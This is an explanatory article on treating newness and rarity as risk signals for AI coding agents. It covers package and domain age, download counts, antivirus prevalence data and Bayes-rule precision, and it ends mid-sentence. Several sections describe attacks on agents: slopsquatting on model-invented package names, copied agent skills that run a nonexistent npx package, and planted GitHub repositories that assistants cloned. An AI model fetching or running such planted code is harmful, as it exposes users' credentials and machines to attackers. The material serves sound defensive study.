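# Newness and rarity as risk signals for the actions of AI agents

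## What does it mean to treat newness or rarity as a warning sign?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task on a computer by running commands, fetching web pages and calling other software. Many of these actions bring in something that a stranger has published. Security products have long judged such things partly by how long they have existed and how many people use them, which can be checked without examining their contents. An agent, or the software around it, can often make the same checks before it acts.

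Suppose a coding agent is adding calendar export to a web application and is about to install a package that seems to fit. The package first appeared yesterday and has 40 downloads. Its age and download count both look like reasons to stop. How strong these reasons are depends on what each figure measures and on how common harmful packages are among new and little-used ones.

A package is a bundle of reusable code, and each published version of it is a release. Programmers get packages from a registry, a public store such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python), where almost anyone can open an account and publish. A package that a project relies on is called a dependency. Dependencies usually have their own dependencies, so one install command may fetch dozens of packages that nobody picked by name. Agents routinely add and change dependencies. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in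 *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) that agents had written for popular GitHub projects. Of these changes, 45% added a dependency and 25.5% moved one to a different version.

### How an install can do harm at once

An npm package can include install scripts, which run commands on the user's machine during installation. Few packages need them, mostly ones that compile native code. *npms defaults are bad* (2026) criticizes npm for running them by default for years, for every direct and indirect dependency. A malicious script can read anything the user or agent running the install can read. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) describes a wave of attacks, across 639 releases of 323 packages, that targeted cloud and GitHub credentials. The scripts stole the credentials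 before any application code ran, even if the user cancelled the install partway through, so deleting the package afterwards does not undo the theft.

The default changed in July 2026 with npm 12, which runs a dependency's install scripts only if the user has explicitly allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). How quickly a bad package does damage therefore depends partly on which version of npm the agent has. The protection is limited because the package's own code still runs as soon as the project uses it, and a coding agent that has just installed a package will usually run the tests next.

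Code can do harm even if it is fetched but never installed. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm called Miasma that planted the same malicious loader in seven kinds of configuration file, for tools including VS Code, Cursor and Claude Code. Some such files run commands when a developer opens the folder. With an ordinary web page, the danger lies more in what the agent does with the content, such as following hidden instructions.

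### Four kinds of age

"New" can describe a package, one of its releases, a domain or a publisher's account, and their ages often differ. For example, npm's public record for a small test package, @registrytest/package, lists the package's creation date as 2 May 2024 and gives a separate date for every release. Release 2.0.0 came out on 30 July 2025, when the package was almost fifteen months old. Even the creation date needs some care, because in this record it is nearly six hours later than the date of release 1.0.0.

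Attackers have exploited the difference between the age of a package and the age of a release. Axios is a long-established and very popular library for making web requests. Whoever compromised it first published a clean version of a new package, plain-crypto-js. *npms defaults are bad* recounts that a second version with the malicious payload followed eighteen hours later, and then a release of axios that depended on it. Checking the age of the axios package would not have raised a flag, but checking the age of the release would have. Checking the age of plain-crypto-js would also have worked, provided that the check covered indirect dependencies.

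Anyone can read release dates on the public npm registry, but other sources do not always supply them. The *minimum release age* documentation for Renovate, a tool that proposes dependency updates, warns that whether a release timestamp is available depends on the package and its source. The feature request *NPM registry* asks GitLab to add timestamps to its own npm-compatible registry so that tools can check a release's age.

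The age of the publisher's account is harder to get. In the npm record above, the publisher's entry has a name and an email address but no date. A checker could find the account's earliest release, which would give a minimum age. That would not help against a stolen account, and GitHub says attacks frequently start with the phishing of existing maintainers. Since June 2026, npm has made high-impact accounts of any age read-only for 72 hours after a suspicious event, either a change of email address or the use of a recovery code.

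The usual measure of a web address's newness is the age of its domain registration. The registration record for a domain name such as example.com includes the date the domain was created. ICANN (2025), the body that coordinates domain names, made a lookup protocol called RDAP the definitive source of these records for generic endings such as .com from 28 January 2025, replacing the older WHOIS. According to DomainTools, a company that sells domain data, RDAP records still include the creation date, though some country endings such as .ru and .it still require WHOIS. The date applies to the whole domain, so a page uploaded this morning to a ten-year-old domain counts as ten years old by this measure.

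### What the usage numbers count

Prevalence is the number of machines, users or projects where something has been observed. For program files, this number comes from telemetry, the reports that security software sends from many machines to its maker. It is visible mostly to the maker's customers. Microsoft's *advanced hunting fileprofile function* returns the number of instances of a file that Microsoft has observed worldwide and the dates it was first and last seen. Its sample query lists files with a count below 15. If Microsoft has no profile for a file, the count is empty, and anyone writing a rule based on the count must decide whether to treat an unknown file as rare.

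Google offers a similar paid service, which by its own figures covers 6.89 billion distinct files and 158 million hostnames over a rolling year. The service reports total sightings separately from the number of distinct organisations. In Google's example, 4,000 sightings inside one organisation are probably a misconfigured machine or other local noise, while 4 sightings in 4 organisations of the same industry may well be a targeted attack. Google does not disclose how many organisations it monitors, so customers cannot convert a count into a percentage of organisations. It also warns against trusting an IP address just because it is common, since many unrelated sites, some of them malicious, can share one address.

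Somebody choosing a package rarely has telemetry, so they use the download count instead. npm's *numeric precision matters*, a post from 2014, defines this as the number of times the registry successfully served the package's archive file. The total includes downloads by build servers, robots that download everything for analysis, and mirrors, which are servers that keep copies of the registry. Dozens of servers copy a new package as soon as it appears, so the calendar package could have reached 40 downloads without any human users. Caches lower the count, since a repeat install from a local copy never reaches the registry.

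PyPI does not display download counts, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* lists inaccuracy and deliberate inflation among the reasons. But the underlying logs are public and record which program made each download. In one of the guide's examples, the testing tool pytest had 26,190,085 downloads in 30 days, of which 24,334,215 came from pip, the standard installer. The other 7% barely affects how popular pytest looks, but on a package with 40 downloads, background traffic could be the entire count. According to PyPI Stats, a site that reports these figures, mirrors are likely to inflate the numbers for less common packages.

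Another measure is the number of dependents, the other packages that declare this one as a dependency. Mirrors do not add to it. But each package lists only what it depends on, so someone has to collect the declarations across a registry to find which packages depend on a given one. Open services such as ecosyste.ms gather the necessary data. Its *@stdlib/time @ 0.3.1*, for example, is an entry for one release of a small library. These counts leave out private projects.

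These figures are all global, but an organisation also has its own. Microsoft's *Investigate a file* describes a screen that shows how many of the organisation's devices had a file in the last 30 days, alongside the file's prevalence on devices elsewhere. A company's in-house payroll program may be on every computer in the company and nowhere else, so a check for global rarity would flag it. A remote-control program with millions of users may never have appeared on the company's accounting server before, and only a check for local rarity would flag it there.

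Some products already block files for being new or rare. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference* describes a Windows rule that stops executable files from running unless they are common enough, old enough or on a trusted list. The reference doesn't give the thresholds, so an administrator can't tell from it how common or old a file must be.

### Why the signals might work

One reason to expect newness and rarity to be linked with harm is that attackers abandon what gets caught. Once a defender identifies a malicious file, package or domain, antivirus makers block the file, the registry deletes the package or browsers block the domain, and the attacker needs a new one. Harmful things therefore tend not to last long or reach many victims, while harmless ones stay in use and gain users. Some attackers also stay rare on purpose. They may generate a slightly different file for each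 victim or, as Google notes of espionage groups, keep their footprint small to avoid discovery.

Newness and rarity are linked to malice only because malicious packages get detected, so the link should be weak where detection is slow. A malicious package that survives long enough is no longer new or rare. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers have published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023. Bots and mirrors may account for a good part of the 40,000 downloads, but a rule that flags very low download counts would include those downloads too.

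The other reason is that time and use give people a chance to notice harm. The longer code has been public and the more people use it, the more likely it is that a scanner or a curious programmer has looked at it. GitHub gives this as the reason Dependabot, its tool for updating dependencies, now waits by default until a release has been public for three days, a delay known as a cooldown.

These two reasons support different actions. If attackers discard what gets caught, then a package's newness is itself evidence of risk. If other people are likely to notice harm, then waiting is useful even where newness is poor evidence, because a warning may arrive in the meantime. Waiting helps only if someone is examining the package, though. A package can sit on a registry for two years without anyone looking at it, so age alone is less reassuring than age combined with use.

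### From a signal to a probability

Even if harmful packages are far more often new than harmless ones are, it does not follow that a new package is probably harmful. Bayes' rule gives the step between the two. In its odds form:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds are the number of harmful items for each harmless one before anyone looks at the signal. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the signal appears on harmful items than on harmless ones, and a ratio near 1 means the signal is uninformative. The posterior odds are the number of harmful items for each harmless one among the items that show the signal.

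Take an invented registry of 10,010 packages, 10 of them harmful. The base rate, the share of harmful items in the population before any signal, is about 0.1%, and the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. A checker flags every package less than a year old:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 3,009 | 7,001 | 10,010 |

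Recall is the share of harmful items that the checker flags, here 9 of 10 packages, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 3,000 of 10,000, or 30%. Dividing 90% by 30% gives a likelihood ratio of 3, and multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1,000 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3 to 1,000. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 9 in 3,009, or 0.3%, so about 997 of every 1,000 alerts are false. Some papers use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false, which here is 99.7% rather than 30%.

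Better recall would barely improve precision, which would still be 0.3% if the checker caught all 10 harmful packages. Fewer false alarms would help much more. If the checker flagged 100 harmless packages instead of 3,000, the likelihood ratio would rise to 90 and precision to 9 in 109, about 8%. Precision also rises when harmful packages are more common. With 1,000 harmful packages alongside the same 10,000 harmless ones, the original checker would flag 900 harmful packages and 3,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be 23%. A precision figure from one population, such as email attachments, may therefore be badly wrong for another, such as packages on npm.

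The calendar package is both new and rarely downloaded. Multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio for each signal is valid only if the two signals are independent among harmful packages and also among harmless ones, but new packages have had little time to collect downloads. Suppose that a count below 100 also has a likelihood ratio of 3 when taken alone. Multiplying by both ratios gives odds of 9 to 1,000. If all 9 of the flagged harmful packages and 2,700 of the 3,000 flagged harmless ones have such a count, the true odds are 9 to 2,700, or about 3.3 to 1,000. That is only slightly higher than the 3 to 1,000 from age alone, because nearly every young package in this registry has few downloads.

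## How often do AI agents choose things that few people use?

The calendar package in the earlier example was a day old and had 40 downloads. If agents often pick packages like that, checks on age and use will raise many alerts, most of them false. The checks will rarely interrupt their work if agents nearly always pick old and popular packages, and most of the evidence suggests that agents prefer well-known ones. The main exception is that a model sometimes makes up a package name by mistake, and somebody else can then publish a package under that name.

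### What agents add to real projects

Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests from five coding agents, including Claude Code, Copilot and OpenAI Codex. They searched the changed files for import statements, which make a library available to a piece of code, and for new entries in the files where a project lists its dependencies. The agents imported at least one library in 29.5% of the pull requests, or 21.8% when excluding the standard libraries that come with a programming language. They added a new dependency in only 345 pull requests (1.3%).

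Those 345 pull requests added 2,128 dependencies, covering 1,119 distinct packages. Twist and Zhang attribute much of this variety to a few pull requests that set up entire new projects and so added many packages at once. A varied list can still consist of well-known packages, and the most frequent additions were familiar ones, such as requests, numpy and pandas in Python. But most of the 1,119 packages came up only once or twice, and some may be obscure, since the study gives no download counts, ages or numbers of dependents for any of them.

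The 1.3% figure may also be too low. Singla and colleagues found about 24,000 added dependencies in what appears to be the same collection of pull requests, more than ten times as many as Twist and Zhang did. This may be partly because Twist and Zhang kept only four language groups and ignored lock files, which list indirect dependencies as well as direct ones. But they found new dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which suggests that their search missed some.

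All the pull requests came from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub users star a project to bookmark it or show approval). Maintainers of such projects may be stricter about new dependencies than someone starting a project alone. A pull request also shows only what the agent proposed to keep. The agent may have installed other packages while working, such as a tool it ran once and removed, and a malicious install script could have stolen credentials by then.

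A quarter of the new dependencies were listed without a version. An installer then normally fetches the latest release, so an agent that picks a ten-year-old package may still install a release published an hour earlier.

### Which libraries models recommend

Other researchers have measured the popularity of the libraries that models recommend, though with models answering single questions rather than agents working on a project. Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, asked six models, including GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek V3, to answer 112 Python questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The models' answers used 47 third-party libraries, with a median of 6,962 GitHub stars and 1,140 dependents, and a median age of 95 months, or almost eight years. These medians count each library once, regardless of how many answers used it,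 so the typical recommendation was probably even more popular.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) also found that eight models heavily favoured established libraries over fast-growing alternatives. Their use of NumPy, a long-established library for numerical work, differed from the reference solutions on up to 45% of tasks. *Addressing Popularity Bias in Third-Party Library Recommendations Using LLMs* (2025) found a similar bias in Llama models. Fine-tuning and a penalty for popular libraries reduced it. A likely cause is that training data contain far more code that uses old, popular libraries than newer ones, and none that uses libraries published after the data were collected.

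Agents seem to use a wider range of libraries. Twist and Zhang counted 3,988 distinct outside libraries among the imports in agents' pull requests, and they suggest that a project's context encourages broader choices. But an agent editing an existing project will often import whatever the project already uses, so the maintainers made some of these choices.

An agent that prefers old libraries should trigger fewer false alarms. The age check in the invented registry flagged 30% of harmless packages, but agents don't pick packages at random. If the harmless packages an agent picks are mostly several years old, the check will flag far less than 30% of them. Precision may still be low, because harmful packages may also be rarer among the agent's picks than in the registry. The Stack Overflow study is too small to estimate either effect, and its questions date from 2018 to 2023, which favours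 libraries that already existed then.

A different problem with old libraries is that a model may call functions that the developers now advise against using. Twist and Zhang cite earlier work that found models doing this, but they did not measure how often agents do it. Neither age nor prevalence would help catch such a call, because an obsolete function is usually old and was once widely used.

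### Names that models invent

A language model generates package names the same way it generates other text, without checking them against a registry. It sometimes produces a plausible name that nobody has published, which researchers call a package hallucination. Registering such a name to catch whoever follows the model's advice is called slopsquatting. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, traces the word to a conversation in April 2025.

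In the largest study, *We Have a Package for You!* (2024, presented at USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, using questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from install commands in the code and by asking each model which packages were needed, then checked the names against lists of everything on PyPI and npm in January 2024. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 440,445 (19.7%) referred to packages that did not exist, under 205,474 distinct names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4 and CodeLlama.

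An invented name is useful to an attacker only if it comes up again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. The name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Of the distinct names, 81% were each produced by just one of the 16 models. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, so a typosquatting detector that looks for near-misses would overlook most of them.

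Newer commercial models do not do much better. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 the same prompts. Invented names made up between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions. The best commercial model in the earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, also had a rate of 3.6%. The open model tested, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer an outlier at 4.8%. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so a package registered under one of those names could reach users of all five.

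These figures are from a corrected version of November 2026. Earlier versions reported higher rates and a list of 127 shared names, partly because Churilov had counted many correct import names as packages that did not exist. In Python, the name used to import a library can differ from the name used to install it. For example, scikit-learn is imported as sklearn.

Small open models still invent many package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models. One of them, with 1.5 billion parameters, invented nearly half of the packages it named. Retrieval, which looks up relevant information and adds it to the prompt, cut the average Python rate to 11.5%.

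Churilov did not test agents that can search. An agent also gets an error if it tries to install a package that doesn't exist, while a model answering a single question gets no such feedback. Once somebody registers the name, the agent no longer gets that error.

### How an invented name becomes a new and rare package

Suppose a model made up the name of the calendar package. At first no package has that name, so the install fails harmlessly. An attacker then asks the same model similar coding questions, finds package names in its answers that are missing from the registry, and publishes a malicious package under one of them. The registry records that day as the package's creation date. No project depends on the package yet, and its first downloads come mostly from mirrors and scanners. When the model next gives that name to another user, the command that used to fail installs the attacker's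 code.

Checking that the package exists would have caught the mistake only before the attacker registered the name, which is why Spracklen and colleagues consider such checks ineffective. Age and use remain informative for a while after registration, because the package is no older than the registration and starts with no users.

The creation date is especially useful when compared with the end of the model's training data. If the model produced the name from memory and the package first appeared after the training data ended, the model cannot have learned the name from people using the package, so either the model invented it or the name is a coincidence. This comparison also works for packages that are several months old, which a rule that flags only packages less than 30 days old would miss. It does not apply to names that the agent found by searching or that the user supplied, and it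 fails if the attacker registered the name before the training data ended.

Few invented names have been registered so far. Churilov checked 2,282 of them against the live registries about six months after the models had produced them, and found that 25 now existed. One had carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so anywhere from one to 23 of the 25 packages could be malicious. If the models mention the registered names as often as the other invented ones, about 1 in 2,000 of their package mentions would have pointed to a newly registered package by the end of the six months.

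At least 23 of the names that the five models suggested had previously belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had since removed. Churilov's list of 104 shared names was accidentally public for six months, but this did not noticeably speed up registration. Only one of the names was registered in that time, about the same rate as for unpublished names. With so few names, the test could have detected only a large effect.

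### Two invented names that researchers registered

In the best-known case, Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, put 2,500 coding questions to several models, which repeatedly suggested the command "pip install huggingface-cli". The huggingface-cli tool exists, but users install it through a package named huggingface_hub. Lanyado published a harmless package under the unused name. Willison (2024), summarizing Lanyado's report, says it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, while *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024. According to ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*, Lanyado also published a dummy package to distinguish downloads by scanners from those by people. Alibaba's installation instructions for the GraphTranslator project included the wrong command,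 according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

It is unclear how many of the downloads came from model output. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* notes that bad advice on forums or users' own errors could also explain them, and someone who knows the tool's name might well guess that the package has the same name. Whatever the cause, a rule that flags very low download counts would soon have stopped flagging this package, so its age would have been a better warning.

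The npm package react-codeshift had far fewer downloads. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name in January 2026. No such package had ever existed, but 237 GitHub repositories already mentioned it. The name looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced it to a single change in October 2025 that added 47 model-written agent skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, to a repository. Two of the skills contained instructions to run react-codeshift with npx, which downloads a package from npm if it is not already on the machine and then runs it. Other users copied the files, mostly by copying the whole repository, and one person put them into more than 30 repositories.

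The empty package had about 74 downloads on its first day, which Eriksen attributes to mirrors and scanners, and then between one and four a day for the next five days. Eriksen thinks the later downloads came from agents following the instructions, because downloads of unused packages normally drop to zero after the first day. But there were only 12 later downloads, and the count doesn't distinguish agents from people following the same instructions. An agent that checked the registry would have seen a new package with hardly any downloads, but one that searched GitHub would have found hundreds of mentions, nearly all copied from one source, and might have concluded that the package was widely used.

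People also write instructions for packages that don't exist. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recounts following the documentation of MikroORM, a database library. The instructions were to run a package called mikro-orm-esm, which nobody had published. An agent that reads such a page can pick up the wrong name without inventing it.

### Invented repositories

Models make similar mistakes with code that is not on a registry. Programs written in Go usually refer to a package by its web address, often on GitHub. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that the models it tested invented more than half of the GitHub addresses they gave for Go packages.

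A GitHub address contains both the owner's name and the repository's name, but users often remember only the repository's. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models for the command to copy a repository, giving only its name. They used ten repositories created in 2025 and five created between 2013 and 2018, and repeated each request 100 times. The models gave a wrong address in 92.4% of answers for the recent repositories and in 0.9% for the old ones. The recent repositories were popular: all ten were trending on GitHub, and most had more than 10,000 stars. The models probably got them wrong because they were too new to be in the training data. In 27% of answers about the recent repositories, the named owner did not exist, so an attacker could have registered that account and put a repository at the address.

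The same researchers then tested agents that could search the web before copying a repository. The results for the recent repositories depended heavily on whether the agent did so:

| Agent and model | Runs with a search | Wrong addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor CLI, two Gemini and two GPT models | 59–99% | 1.5–8% |
| Cursor CLI, Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 0% |
| Cursor CLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 71.5% |
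| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 15% | 82% |

In another experiment, which varied the wording of the request, Cursor CLI gave the right address in 93.4% of cases when it searched and in 0.9% when it did not. Small changes in wording affected whether it searched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never searched when asked to "clone" a repository, but it searched in 80% of runs when asked to print the command for cloning it. For one repository that shared its name with others, the agents chose a wrong address about half the time for some wordings, even when they searched.

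To see whether agents would fetch a planted repository, Spira and colleagues registered an invented address for librepods, a project with more than 24,000 stars. Six coding assistants each copied the planted version in 7 to 20 of 20 trials. Both age and popularity would have been useful signals, since the real project dated from September 2024 and the planted one was new and had no comparable following. The star count is the clearer warning sign, because a rule based on age alone would also flag many trending projects that users want, some of which were only weeks old when they became popular.

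### Invented web domains

Models also make up web addresses. *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a test with 913 well-known brands and 685,339 prompts. Two models produced 2.1 million distinct addresses, of which 809,455 (37%) did not lead to a working site. From these, Unit 42 identified about 250,000 unregistered domains. The 37% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers designed the prompts to draw out invented addresses and both models were small, cheap ones from 2025.

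The count of 250,000 unregistered domains is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. Unit 42 classifies only about 87,600 of the failed addresses as being on an unregistered domain. Each such domain must account for at least one address, so there should be at most about 87,600 of them, unless the two figures use different definitions.

Criminals later registered some of the domains. On 8 March 2026 the models produced addresses on an unregistered domain that resembled the domain of a postal service's online marketplace. Somebody registered it 23 days later and set up a phishing site, which imitates a trusted site to steal payment details and passwords. Another domain was registered 51 days after the models produced it. A check on domain age would have flagged both sites when they went up. It would have been less useful for a third domain, which imitated a bank in the United Arab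 Emirates and had been registered 11 months before the models produced it.

These cases do not show that criminals got the names from a model, or that any model sent a victim to the sites. Combining a brand with a word such as "login" or "business" is an obvious choice for a person as well as a model. Unit 42 describes the bank's case as a model and a criminal independently producing the same name.

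## What does antivirus telemetry show about rare programs?

Antivirus makers can test whether rarity is a sign of harm, because their telemetry covers the program files on millions of machines. The result depends on which files they count. A file found on only one machine was no more likely to be malicious than any other program file on Windows computers, but among programs that people downloaded from the web, those without a track record were malicious far more often than the rest. The main measurements date from 2010 to 2015, and newer ones are only partial.

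### Most program files exist on one machine

In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (2017), Li, Roundy and colleagues studied billions of program files that appeared on 100 million computers over twelve months. The data came from Norton antivirus users who had agreed to share it. A singleton is a file that appears on exactly one machine. The software identifies each file by a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so two files that differ by a single bit count as different even if they do the same thing.

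In 2015, about 89% of all program files were singletons (files found on only one machine), up from 81% in 2012. At the moment when antivirus software must decide whether to let a file run, the share is 94%, because some files that will later spread have so far reached only one machine.

Most known malware files were also singletons, 75% in 2012 and 86% in 2015. Many malware authors vary the file for each victim and also compress or encrypt their programs to hinder analysis, which changes the hash too. But harmless singletons outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1.

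### Why harmless files are so often unique

The largest source of harmless singletons in the Norton data was .NET, Microsoft's framework for building Windows software. Developers ship .NET programs in an intermediate form, which the user's machine compiles into a version suited to its own hardware, so the resulting file is usually unique to that machine. Microsoft's Active Server Pages, a system for building websites, generates at least one program file for every page that uses .NET code, and these files have the most common naming pattern among the harmless singletons.

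Some companies embed a serial number or licence key in the program file, which gives each customer's copy its own hash. Others run their programs through rewriting tools that protect against tampering, for example to stop players of a free game from unlocking paid features. An interrupted download can also look like a singleton, because a partial file has a different hash from the complete one.

A small share of machines hold most singletons, which are files found on only one machine. More than 94% of machines had fewer than 100 singletons each, while website software can generate thousands on one machine. Compiler-related tools such as Visual Studio were among the strongest predictors that a machine would have harmless singletons. Coding agents often work on machines with these tools, and an agent that compiles a program usually creates a file that exists nowhere else.

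The 80 to 1 ratio can't be carried over to packages, because everyone who installs a given release from npm normally downloads the same archive. A package seen on one machine is rare because only one person has installed it.

### What a rule against singletons would catch

Combining the 2015 percentages with the 80 to 1 ratio gives a rough picture of 100,000 program files:

| | On one machine | On several machines | Total |
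|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,100 | 180 | 1,280 |
| Harmless | 87,900 | 10,820 | 98,720 |
| Total | 89,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 |

A rule that flags every singleton has a recall of 86% and a false-positive rate of 89%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.97. Its precision is 1,100 in 89,000, or 1.2%, slightly below the base rate of 1.3%, so the rule works no better than picking files at random.

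The ratio and the percentages come from different extracts of the Norton data, and the 86% covers only identified malware. Antivirus makers may well miss unique malware more often than common malware, in which case the true share is higher than 86%. But the rule would still work poorly even if every malicious file were a singleton, because it flags 89% of harmless files and the likelihood ratio would be only 1.12.

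The rule would also miss many kinds of malware entirely. Li and colleagues studied 800 malware families (groups of related malicious programs). About 31% of the families consisted entirely of singletons, and these produced over 80% of all malicious singletons. Another 60% had no singletons. Each file from those families infects several machines, so they account for a larger share of infections than of malicious files.

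Security companies have nevertheless found rarity useful. *What's The Deal With Prevalence* (Patel, 2016) explains why F-Secure, a Finnish antivirus company, relies on it. In a random sample of malicious programs from early 2013, 99.7% were rare among F-Secure's customers. This figure measures recall, and we can't judge precision without a matching figure for harmless files. According to Patel, F-Secure first sets aside files it knows to be clean or malicious, with the help of signatures from trusted software makers, and considers rarity only for the remaining unknown files. That could work much better than flagging every rare file, if the first step removes most of the harmless ones.

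### Adding information about the file itself

Li and colleagues tested something similar on a set of 16 million harmless and 200,000 malicious singletons, which has the same 80 to 1 mix. Their system works in three steps:

1. It predicts from the software on a machine whether the machine is likely to have many harmless singletons.
2. It discards files whose name, location and size closely match those of typical harmless singletons. The match must be closer on machines where such files are unexpected.
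3. A classifier judges the remaining files by their names, their internal structure and the Windows functions they use.

The system had a recall of 92% and a false-positive rate of 1.4%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 66, compared with roughly 1 for rarity alone. Given 1,000 malicious and 80,000 harmless singletons, it would flag about 920 malicious and 1,120 harmless ones, so more than half of its alerts would be false (a precision of about 45%).

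The same classifier performed much worse when the researchers skipped the filtering in the second step and trained it with the obviously harmless files included. It is also not entirely clear which files the two rates describe. The experiments section gives them for the whole system, but the abstract describes the 92% as a share of the malicious singletons "remaining", which could mean after filtering. The training filter left about 9 harmless files for each malicious one. If the rates applied to that mix, precision would be about 88%, but the filter would already have removed 7% of the malware.

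Even a false-positive rate far below 1.4% can be too high for software that deletes files automatically. In 2014, researchers at Georgia Tech and Symantec, then the maker of Norton antivirus, wrote that academics often consider a rate of 0.1% good, but that a product that wrongly removed 1 in 1,000 harmless files would disrupt most customers' machines.

### Rare files from the largest software companies

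Many rare files carry the names of well-known software companies. *A Large-Scale Study of File Prevalence* (Jonas, Herley and colleagues, 2011) analysed reports from 20.7 million computers whose owners had run a Microsoft tool to check whether they could upgrade to Windows 7. The tool reported 36.9 million distinct files, half of which appeared on only one machine. The company names that appeared most often in those single-machine files were Microsoft, Symantec, Sun and Adobe, which were also the top four for all files. Microsoft's name was on 9.2% of the single-machine files and 7.9% of all files.

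Frequent updates partly explain why there are so many distinct files. The researchers installed two versions of the Chrome browser released ten days apart and compared a folder of 64 files from each. In the newer version, 63 of the files had a different hash but the same name and size. An ordinary update can therefore reset a file's age and prevalence to zero, even for a program as popular as Chrome.

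The share of singletons was lower than in the Norton data, probably because the upgrade tool mainly recorded programs that users had formally installed. It also left out the supporting files known as DLLs, which .NET and website software create in large numbers.

Singletons can make up half of all distinct files and still be a tiny fraction of what a typical user has. The average machine had 756 files, most of them common. By the end of the study, 99.8% of the files on a new machine were already known, and each new machine added only about 1.6 files that no earlier machine had reported.

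This makes a rule against rare files look more practical, but it would still disrupt many people. Although 77.5% of machines had no singletons, blocking them would have affected the other 22.5%. A stricter rule would have affected far more:

| Block a file unless it is also on at least | Machines with a blocked file |
|---|---|
| 1 other machine | 22.5% |
| 32 other machines | 51% |
| 256 other machines | 73% |

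Jonas and colleagues estimated that at least 99.5% of the files in their data were not malware, so nearly all of these blocks would have been mistakes. They concluded that rarity alone could not justify blocking a file. They suggested using prevalence to decide which files human analysts should examine first, since a wrong verdict on a common file affects more people.

### Files that nobody ever identifies

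The calculations so far assume that someone has worked out which files are malicious, but for rare files this is often untrue. *Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads*, by Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci, covers 1.8 million program files that 1.1 million users of Trend Micro's security software downloaded in 2014. Almost 90% of the files appeared on only one machine. The researchers compared the files with lists of known software and the verdicts of more than 50 antivirus products, checked again almost two years later, and still could not label 83% of them. About 69% of the machines had downloaded and run at least one of these unknown files.

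The researchers confirmed 9.9% of the files as malicious and 2.3% as harmless, and judged another 4.8% to be probably malicious or probably harmless. The rest were unclassified, so the true share of malicious files could be anywhere from about 10% to about 95%. About a third of the confirmed malicious files were adware and other unwanted programs, which many users would consider a nuisance rather than an attack.

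Among files with a confirmed label in the Trend Micro data, malicious ones outnumber harmless ones by about 4 to 1, whereas the Norton data had 80 harmless singletons for each malicious one. Much of the difference comes from how Trend Micro collected its data. The software reported a download only if the user ran the file, fewer than 20 of the monitored machines had already downloaded it, and the web address was not on a trusted list. These rules removed most downloads of popular programs and all updates from large software makers such as Microsoft. Nearly every file left in the study is rare, so it cannot be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for rarity.

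The unknown files were much rarer than the labeled ones. This makes rarity hard to evaluate as a risk signal, because researchers can calculate precision and recall only on files they can label, and the rarest files are the hardest to label. A detector that does well in such a test may do worse on the files that users encounter.

Rahbarinia and colleagues labelled 28% of the unknown files using rules about who had signed them, how users had downloaded them and what tools had packed them, though nobody could check most of these labels. A digital signature ties a program to a named publisher. Of the malicious files, 66% were signed, compared with 31% of the harmless files, so a signature alone was not reassuring. It was more useful to know whether the signer had previously signed malware.

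### Why SmartScreen's warnings were right more often

Microsoft built a similar idea into Internet Explorer 9 in 2011. The browser's SmartScreen security feature warned users when they downloaded a program that had not yet established a reputation. According to Microsoft's *SmartScreen® Application Reputation in IE9*, 1 in 14 program downloads later turned out to be malware. Of the programs that triggered the warning, between 25% and 70% were malware, depending on the day.

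One in 14 is prior odds of 1 to 13. A precision of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, so the likelihood ratio is 13 ÷ 3, or about 4. A precision of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, which gives a ratio of about 30. The warning was thus a much better signal than being a singleton in the Norton data:

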